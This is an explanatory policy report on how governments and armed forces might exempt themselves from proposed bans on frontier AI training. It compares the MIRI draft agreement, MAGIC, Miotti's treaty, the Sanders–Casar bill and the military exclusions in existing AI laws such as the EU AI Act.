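# Government and military self-exemption from domestic bans on frontier AI development

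## What does it mean for a government to exempt itself from its own AI ban?

A government exempts itself from its own AI ban when a rule, omission or practice leaves its agencies free to do what it forbids others to do. The ban here is on frontier AI development, which means training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several proposals would have states ban it entirely or allow it only at one international developer, and each state would implement the ban through its own national law. Whether that law would also cover the state's armed forces and intelligence agencies can depend on details such as one word in a definition or who may enter a building.

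The bans are still proposals. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and the United Kingdom to ban superintelligent AI, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. The American bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

### How a law measures a training run

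An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from a large amount of data. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

That total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives the size of the run.

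Governments have already used training-compute totals to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the order, since revoked, had a second trigger for very large data centres. The duties attached to these thresholds include notifying the government, testing the model and securing it against theft. A development ban uses the same kind of number as a limit on training compute.

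The most detailed draft of such a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) already placed 10^24 below the frontier at the time. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the American bill would pause development above 10^25 operations.

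The ban counts arithmetic, even though the worry is about what a model can do, because it has to apply before the model exists. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before someone trains it. A developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this ease of early identification as the main reason laws rely on the measure.

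Training compute is still a crude measure. Heim and Koessler defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, and argue that it generally should not determine a model's final restrictions by itself. A ban based on compute alone goes further than they recommend. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues against defining the frontier by inputs instead of by observed effects in real use. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so a fixed ceiling permits steadily more capable models.

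Counting compute is crude, but it happens to be useful for the question of self-exemption because the count does not depend on who owns the chips or why they are running. A run of 10^25 FLOP counts the same in a company's data centre and on an army base. If the law treats the two runs differently, the difference must come from another part of the law or from its enforcement.

### From treaty to prosecutor

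Under an international monopoly, states reserve frontier AI development for one jointly governed body and forbid it everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Scher and colleagues' draft has no such body at the outset, but its ban would work through much the same chain.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, each state would promise not to conduct training runs above the ceiling and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct them. The first promise covers the state's own ministries and armed forces, and the second covers everyone else.

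A treaty binds states, so each state needs a national statute to turn it into rules that bind engineers and companies. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the treaty on ozone-depleting substances. A statute for an AI ban would create an offence for prosecutors to charge and give a regulator powers to track chips and inspect data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes such a regime as one that states implement domestically and verify internationally, so that each can be confident its rivals are complying.

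The bodies that make and enforce a ban are all outsiders with power over a company. A defence ministry, however, is part of the state that signs the treaty. When parliament drafts the statute, the ministry can lobby over the definitions from inside the government. The regulator is another department, quite possibly a weaker one, and the prosecutor works for the same state.

A legislature can also implement the two promises unequally. It may write the promise not to *permit* frontier training into criminal law but trust the executive to keep the promise not to *conduct* it. If the executive then conducts such training, the state breaches the treaty, although nobody has committed a crime under its law.

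A ban's penalties are also hard to apply to a government agency. Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent systems. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and entities would face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter. An agency has no charter to cancel, so only the prison terms would have much force against it, and those require a prosecutor willing to charge officials for carrying out government policy.

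### Training, buying and contracting

A development ban concerns the making of models. An army that buys a finished model to sort satellite images has not trained anything, and Scher and colleagues' draft expressly tries to preserve the use of existing AI. Military use is a subject for other legislation, such as *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Senate that, according to its title, concerns use by the Department of Defense.

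Rules on releasing a model differ from rules on training one. Another Senate bill, S. 2938 (text on congress.wiki), would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting certain duties. The bill's threshold is 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket. A model that a ministry trains and keeps on its own servers might never enter commerce, so a state could regulate deployment strictly and leave secret military training untouched. It could also forbid its army to train frontier models but let the army use any model it can buy, including any that an international developer releases.

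Further training of a bought model falls between the two. A ministry might take a finished commercial model and train it further on classified documents. Scher and colleagues count that as a training run, with a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that such fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the original run. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^23 FLOP, exactly the ceiling. Heim and Koessler also report estimates that improvements after the original run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in its size. A ministry could therefore gain a good deal of capability without needing an exemption from the ban.

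Who does the training also matters. A ministry can use its own staff and chips, or it can hire a contractor, which is a company with employees, a charter and usually other customers it wants to keep. A law that forbids any "person" to train will normally apply to a company but may not apply to a ministry. An ordinary statute can therefore restrict a military project through its contractor, unless the contractor shares the ministry's legal protection. An "exempt programme" is frontier training that the ban does not cover, whether a government agency does it or a contractor does it on the agency's behalf.

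### Four routes through one data centre

A hypothetical case shows how a government can end up with an exempt programme. A state has joined a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and has passed a statute to carry it out. Its defence ministry pays a contractor to train a model for intelligence analysis at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. The training takes place in a classified data centre on a military base. The ministry owns the building and its 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contractor's security-cleared engineers operate them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 5,000 would finish the ministry's run in a little over three weeks.

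A government can exempt itself in writing, with a clause stating that the statute does not apply to national defence. The defence ministry is then exempt, but a contractor's position depends on the drafting. An exclusion for defence purposes would cover the company's work, while one for named agencies might not. Such clauses are common in AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the EU AI Act's exclusion of systems for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes the clearest instance, and finds comparable ones across its sample. Anyone can read these clauses, so other states can at least object before development starts. It may be harder to find out what rules govern the exempted work instead. The same survey observes that rules in this area are often unpublished, and that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any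 exist.

A government can exempt itself through a statute's silence. Suppose a statute provides that no person may train a model above a set ceiling, but never mentions the government. A ministry wants to hire a contractor to train such a model. The contractor appears to be a "person" under the statute, but it is unclear whether the ministry is. The ministry's lawyers write an opinion that the statute does not bind the ministry, or the contractor when acting on its behalf. The contractor relies on that opinion and signs the contract. Unless someone challenges the lawyers' reading in court, it stands, and members of parliament who thought they had voted for a universal ban may never learn of it.

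**A licence or waiver** lets an authority approve a run that would otherwise be illegal, under a statute that covers both the ministry and the contractor. Such a power is not suspicious in itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training. An international monopoly needs at least one such permission, for the monopolist.

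What an exemption means depends mostly on who grants it. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let an international technical body allow training runs above the ceiling, under its oversight, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director deems safe. The United States and China, the first members of the agreement's council, could each veto the permission. A defence ministry seeking it would have to describe its project to foreigners and accept that a rival might refuse. Under a national waiver, the defence minister would instead ask a cabinet colleague. The training would then be lawful at home and recorded in a signed, perhaps classified, document, but the treaty might still forbid it.

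**Nobody can enforce the ban at the site.** In this case, the exemption exists only in practice. The statute binds everyone and allows no waivers, so the ministry and the contractor are breaking the law. But the regulator's staff lack the clearance to enter the base, the treaty's inspectors have no right to enter it, and the prosecutor cannot obtain the records that would prove the offence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They allow lighter inspection at sensitive facilities, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, but still insist that someone verify what the chips are doing. The pressure for lighter inspection would be considerable because the ordinary procedure is very intrusive. Even for a training run below the ceiling, in the monitored band, the draft requires the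 state to report all training code and data and to obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility. An intelligence agency seems very unlikely to accept those terms for its own archives.

The ministry might also decline to declare the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: controlling the chips in known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first as the facilities that matter get smaller. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss anything smaller, including the invented site, which has half that many.

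Sales records might not expose the site either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owns them, and that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The ministry's 5,000 chips would not stand out among these. A whistleblower among the contractor's engineers might still reveal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten also think it feasible to track every new chip from the factory onwards. If states did so, the ministry would need to have bought its chips before the tracking began.

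## Do the proposed bans and monopolies cover governments?

The international proposals for a ban or a monopoly do cover governments, and one explicitly includes military work. They give much less detail on the national statutes that would apply the ban to a defence ministry. The main American bill, by contrast, would be a national statute with real penalties, but its sponsors wrote it with technology companies in mind, and their summary leaves open whether it would bind the Pentagon.

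### Who makes the promise

MAGIC, the proposed multinational consortium, is the broadest proposal, since its member states would enforce a moratorium on all advanced AI development except the consortium's own. Taken literally, that includes development by a member's own army. But the proposal deliberately sets aside what legislation states would need to enforce the moratorium and whether they would ever agree to one. States would exempt themselves in that legislation. Two members could sincerely accept the monopoly and then pass different laws, one explicitly covering the armed forces and the other forbidding frontier training by "any person". The general principle would not settle whether the second law was good enough.

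Miotti (2023), one of MAGIC's three proposers, drafted treaty language in the same year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have each state prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a compute limit. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes", regardless of how much compute they use. Neither clause has an exception for defence or national security. The treaty does not name intelligence agencies, but both clauses appear to cover them, since an agency is military if it belongs to the armed forces and civilian otherwise.

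The weak point is that states would undertake to *prohibit* military development, a wording that suits companies better than armies. A government usually just refrains from ordering its army to do something, rather than forbidding it. This gives a state caught with a secret programme a weak argument that it had issued a prohibition and one of its agencies had disobeyed. The argument is weak because international law treats the acts of a state's army as the state's own, and because Miotti's summary of the same article has states agree "not to develop" such systems. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem with a separate promise not to conduct the forbidden training.

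Scher and colleagues are also more openly suspicious of governments. They want an agreement that covers all relevant companies and governments. They expect every party to demand assurance that the others are not running secret AI projects, and providing it is one of the agreement's main aims. They are concerned because of how soon they think others could catch up during a partial halt. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

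Scher and colleagues defend the leading role of the United States and China on the agreement's council because it reflects where power lies. But the governments best placed to run an exempt programme would then have the most say over the rules prohibiting such programmes.

Other work on international AI governance does not try to bind armed forces. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), for example, leaves out military AI. A civilian regime is easier to negotiate in one respect, because states do not have to discuss their military activities. Its aim is also more modest, since oversight of commercial developers can work reasonably well without covering armies, whereas a monopoly on AI development has to bind them too. However, a state could comply fully with a civilian regime while its defence ministry trained models of any size.

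### What an army would have to give up

The drafts also differ in how much they would take away from armed forces that have never trained a frontier model. Miotti's ban extends to possession and use, and its upper limit, the Moratorium Threshold, starts at 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models exceed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which they put at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download either model, and plenty of ministries may already have done so. An army would have to delete its copies under Miotti's treaty but could keep using them under Scher and colleagues' agreement, because the agreement's 10^24 FLOP ceiling applies to new training.

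Miotti's version is the more thorough of the two, and it would prevent ministries from buying AI systems they are not allowed to build. It would also give every defence ministry a reason to ask for an exemption, including the great majority that have no plans to train AI systems.

Below the ceiling, both drafts allow but regulate training within a band. The band begins at 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's draft and 10^22 in Scher and colleagues'. A single A100 GPU at full speed would reach the first threshold in a little over five weeks and the second in about a year, so a modest military project, such as a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage, could easily enter the band.

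In that band, Miotti requires "any entity" that develops or uses a system to show that it follows suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessment and third-party auditing. "Any entity" is broad enough to include an army, but the clause does not contain the phrase "civilian or military". A lawyer seeking a military exemption would notice that the clauses before and after this one do mention the military.

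Miotti's treaty also has a more technical gap, because its unit of computation counts only single-precision operations, meaning arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Developers do much of their training on shorter numbers, which chips process faster, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what training runs cost. If a ministry trained a model mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, a literal reader could argue that most of the run did not count towards the limit. That reading would defeat the purpose of the treaty, and the separate ban on human-level AI would still apply. States could also correct the definition when they meet to review the threshold, which the treaty requires at least once a year. Until they did, though, a government or a company could use the definition as an excuse.

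Scher and colleagues add two prohibitions that do not depend on anyone measuring a training run. The first bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The ministry in the earlier example had 5,000 in a classified data centre, about 300 times the limit, so its state would have broken the agreement before the contractor's engineers started work. A state could dispute what a training run was for or how to count its operations, but it could not plausibly dispute that 5,000 chips exceed the limit.

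The second prohibition covers research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms let a developer get more capability out of the same compute. It also covers research that would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrow, but they could matter a good deal to governments, which employ many researchers who never train a large model. For example, studying how to disguise what a data centre is doing is fairly ordinary work for an intelligence agency, and it would presumably fall under the restriction on research that undermines verification.

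These provisions would not ban military AI altogether, since armies could still train small models under both drafts. Miotti also includes a separate article in which states promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the AI arms race, which suggests that the rest of the treaty would not end it.

### When the suspect is a government

Miotti's treaty is complete in scope but leaves many of its mechanisms to later negotiation. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, and this duty is not limited to civilian sites. They would also accept that verification must be able to find secret facilities. But the treaty leaves the right of independent evaluators to investigate inside a country to a future protocol, and the agency that would enforce it to future talks.

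The reporting rules work better against private groups than against states. A state that suspects "an individual or group" of developing highly dangerous AI must report it to the UN Security Council. If the group turns out to be an agency of one of the Council's five permanent members, that state can veto any action the Council proposes. States must also report any suspected breach of Miotti's proposed treaty. If two governments disagree about what happened, they must consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. No court or agency would have the power to decide that a defence ministry had broken the ban.

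The draft separates civilian from military developers in one place. It would set up a communication channel for civilian developers and require them to share evidence of dangerous AI development. Military laboratories would have no matching duty, although their governments would. An engineer in a military laboratory would have to rely on the treaty's whistleblower protection, which covers anyone who reports dangerous or unlawful development to the state or to a trusted international body. The international body matters most here, because an engineer on a secret government programme who reported it to the state would be reporting it to the people who ordered it.

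The future agency would also study very powerful AI. It could lift Miotti's Moratorium Threshold if it found compelling evidence that people could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This arrangement is looser than MAGIC's monopoly, since lifting the threshold would remove the compute limit for armies and companies alike. The separate ban on human-level AI has no such provision, so states would probably have to amend the treaty before anyone could use the extra compute to build human-level AI.

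### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how a legislature might write a ban before any treaty exists. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, followed a day later and went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026).

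The bill's permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and its temporary pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 "integer or floating-point operations". That wording avoids the problem with Miotti's 32-bit definition. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year.

The Standard reports that nobody bound by the pause could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, until the department had its full staff and its safety rules. If the pause bound defence ministries, one that had bought a large commercial model could not adapt it to classified documents during that time.

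The sponsors narrowed the permanent ban between announcing the bill and introducing it. The first summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. A government laboratory that built a system equal to human experts, but no better, might therefore have breached the ban under the first definition but not under the second.

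Neither summary lists an exception for defence, intelligence or national security. This is weak evidence that the bill has none, because a one-page summary has little room for exceptions and its writers have little reason to advertise them. The summaries also do not list the armed forces among those the ban would cover. They use the phrase "no person or entity", and the courts would have to decide whether it includes a federal agency.

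Other features of the bill suggest that the drafters were thinking about companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control, and takes all its examples of failure from AI companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, a step that an agency keeping its models secret would never reach.

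The bill's prison terms might not reach government officials. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), they would apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law. A general who approves a military training run does not decide for a company, and it would be strange to call him unaffiliated. If that description is accurate, the bill could ban an act by a government agency and still leave no official to prosecute. The contractor's executives would be much more exposed to prosecution, since they are plainly company decision-makers.

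The bill would probably affect military work most through contractors. Besides development, Tom's Guide lists deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence among the forbidden acts, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Hong Kong, adds possessing and funding it. A federal agency that paid a company to build such a system would be funding it, and would acquire it on delivery. If the agency is an "entity", it would have broken the law at least twice without training anything. If it is not, the company would still be liable for its own part, and the agency would have to find its own engineers.

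One part of the bill may cover work that the government already does. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are systems that can deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar also told reporters that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The people who lawfully design nuclear weapons in the United States work for the government or its contractors. If the bill applies to them, it restricts the nuclear weapons laboratories. If not, this provision only adds to existing laws against private bomb-making. The sponsors do not say in their public statements whether the bill applies to the laboratories.

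The new department would handle enforcement and could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. The president would appoint its secretary, as with the secretary in charge of the armed forces. Any dispute over an order to shut down a military system would therefore be between two members of the same cabinet, and the president would settle it.

The bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times gave it long odds, but in a Congress controlled by Republicans. Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, as Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda. President Trump remains an obstacle, since he told the United Nations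 in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The present bills will also lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors could then name federal agencies in the text, and the defence committees could ask for an exemption.

The table compares the four proposals that would ban frontier development.

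| Proposal | Who is bound | What is banned | Threshold | Military and intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states, which enforce the moratorium | All advanced AI development outside the consortium | A compute limit | Within the general wording; the proposal leaves national legislation aside |
| Miotti's treaty | States | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use; also human-level AI and superintelligence at any compute | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | Military work banned expressly; silent on intelligence agencies by name |
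| Scher and colleagues' agreement | States, for their own conduct and for what they permit | New large training runs, unmonitored concentrations of chips, some research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Covered by the promise not to conduct training; lighter inspection at sensitive sites |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Any "person or entity" | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI until safety rules exist | Capability for the ban; 10^25 operations for the pause | The sponsors' summary is silent |

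## How do existing AI laws treat armed forces and intelligence agencies?

No state has enacted a ban on frontier AI development, so the nearest evidence of how legislators would treat their own armed forces comes from the AI laws they have already passed or drafted. Most of these laws don't cover military and intelligence work. Some have a purpose-based exclusion, which applies to systems intended for certain uses regardless of who builds them, while others have an agency-based exclusion, which exempts particular bodies for any purpose. Several regulate only systems that are placed on the market, so they don't cover a model that its developer keeps in-house.

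### The word "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains an unusually detailed exclusion. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it covers a company that builds a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. It also exempts systems that have not been marketed or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for the same purposes. That would cover an ally's software whose analysis a European agency reads.

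The EU AI Act exempts AI systems only when they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, explains how this applies to mixed uses. If an army's system is later used for police or humanitarian work, even temporarily, it comes under the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the company must comply from the start, but an army's use of the system for defence is exempt. If an army adapts a civilian product for defence, that use is also exempt.

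The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act depends on how a system is used, so the same program can be exempt in a barracks but not in a police station. The European Commission's public guidance describes the exempt systems more loosely, as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national-security purposes. Under Article 2(3), a system's design alone would not keep it exempt once an army lent it to the police.

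The Act treats the police much more strictly. It bans them from using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places, except for a short list of aims such as finding kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority has to approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if it is refused. They must also notify regulators of each use, and the Commission publishes yearly reports that omit sensitive operational details. An intelligence agency that ran the same cameras purely for national security would face none of these requirements under the Act. The drafters accommodated operational secrecy in the police rules without exempting the police entirely, and they evidently could have done the same for armed forces.

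### Systems and models

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models. A development ban concerns models, which the Act distinguishes from systems. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

This omission matters less than it might, because the duties on general-purpose models begin only when a developer places the model on the market. That means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. A ministry or company that trains an enormous model and only stores it therefore has nothing to comply with.

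On a literal reading of the EU's AI Act, a defence ministry that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and used it for intelligence analysis could be required to give the EU's AI Office a notification and a risk assessment for the model, even though the system around it is exempt. The Act's definition of a "provider" includes public authorities and agencies. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system counts as having placed the model on the market once it puts that system into service, which includes supplying it for its own use. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that do not affect anyone's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

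The ministry could argue that this reading would probably fail in court, because a more general sentence in Article 2(3) keeps the whole Act from affecting member states' responsibility for national security.

The ministry's lawyers would presumably start with that sentence. But the exclusion fits the rules on models only loosely, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of companies that sell products.

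Even the earliest duty would not stop a training run, because a provider may continue training after notifying the AI Office. The provider must notify the office within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it, which can be before training ends.

### Treaties and laws outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty with a broader exclusion. Under Article 3 of the Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that, according to the treaty's official commentary, it applies to any type of entity. The exemption would therefore also cover contractors.

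The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts armed forces more fully than intelligence agencies. Matters of national defence fall outside the treaty altogether, while national-security activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions (European Commission, 2025). The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion alone would cover most training runs, including civilian ones.

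South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI used solely for national defence or national security and leaves the details to a presidential decree. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and likewise limited both to the non-military domain. Neither body can forbid anything, so the limit mainly means that governments would have to discuss military AI, including each other's training runs, elsewhere.

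China's Data Security Law and Cybersecurity Law leave military data and military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The country's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A military laboratory could rely on either this exclusion or the military ones in the two laws.

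### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to produce safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Both laws reserve some duties for "large" developers, which they identify partly by gross revenue, but an army is funded by appropriations and has no revenue in the ordinary sense.

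SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model or starts to, so it can cover a company that does not yet have a product. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. These exceptions matter mostly to contractors, since a state has little power over federal agencies.

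The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains the same phrase about lawful activity. It defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model must also be offered or used in such commerce, and its training must exceed 10^26 operations.

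An agency that trained a model of that size and kept it for its own use would probably fall outside these definitions. The bill requires both the developer and the model to be in commerce. A lawyer could argue that the agency operates in commerce because it bought its chips across state lines, but using the model to analyse intelligence for one's own government is hard to describe as trade. If a court did find that the agency was a frontier developer, the phrase about lawful activity would still protect it. Most of the bill's safety duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident, and which excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

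That definition also limits the bill's strongest power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. But the Secretary could not base an order on a risk that arose from lawful federal activity. If a contractor lost control of a model while training it for the Pentagon, the company and the government could argue at length over whose activity created the risk.

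The bill would otherwise subject contractors to considerably more regulation than agencies. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons may postpone its public report if it first sends the report to the Commerce Department. Large developers must also register before they develop a frontier model. A developer counts as large only if it has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a specialist firm using chips that the Pentagon had paid for might not qualify.

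Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the provider of a frontier model to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its trained parameters, or weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The provider would also have to register the model. Neither duty would apply to a model that an agency trained for itself and kept, because the model would never enter commerce. The bill identifies frontier models by dangerous capabilities instead of compute, but this would not extend either duty to unreleased models.

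Warner's bill would also require outside developers to submit their models to an intelligence agency, the NSA. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, because the NSA could offer guidance but not block a release. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites but does not require companies to submit their models for cybersecurity testing before release.

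American national-security agencies' rules for their own AI mainly govern how it is used. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and a 2024 presidential memorandum directed national-security agencies to manage the risks of the AI they use. Neither document limited training compute.

The table sorts the main laws and bills by type. China's arrangement only roughly fits the agency-based type, because military matters go to the military's own command and may still be regulated.

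| Law, treaty or bill | What it leaves out | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systems | Exclusively military, defence or national-security uses | Purpose-based |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Models before anyone places them on the market | Market gap |
| Council of Europe convention | National-security activities and defence; most research before release | Purpose-based, with a market gap |
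| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for defence or national security | Purpose-based |
| China's data and network security laws | Military data and networks, left to the Central Military Commission | Roughly agency-based |
| China's generative AI measures | Technology not offered to the public | Market gap |
| California's SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity; conflicts with federal contracts | Agency-based |
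| FRONTIER Act | Models outside commerce; risks from lawful federal activity | Market gap and agency-based |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Models that never enter commerce | Market gap |

### Back to the classified data centre

In the earlier example, the contractor's run for the defence ministry uses 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American thresholds. The same chips would need about eight months to reach those thresholds. But the drafting techniques would work the same way for a run of any size.

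A purpose-based exclusion would exempt both the ministry and the contractor while the model serves only intelligence work. The law would apply to any other use, such as if the contractor sold a version to a bank. This is sensible for a product law, because it protects the bank's customers when they need it. A development ban with the same exclusion would have failed by then, because the model would already exist.

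It is also hard to say what a general-purpose model is "exclusively" for while it is still in training. A model that sorts intercepted messages could also write software or draft letters, and during training the best evidence of its purpose may be the ministry's own account. If a ban borrowed the EU's wording, the ministry could claim that any model it promised to keep for its own use was exempt. An opponent could reply, with some justification, that no general-purpose model has an exclusive purpose, so the exemption covers none of them.

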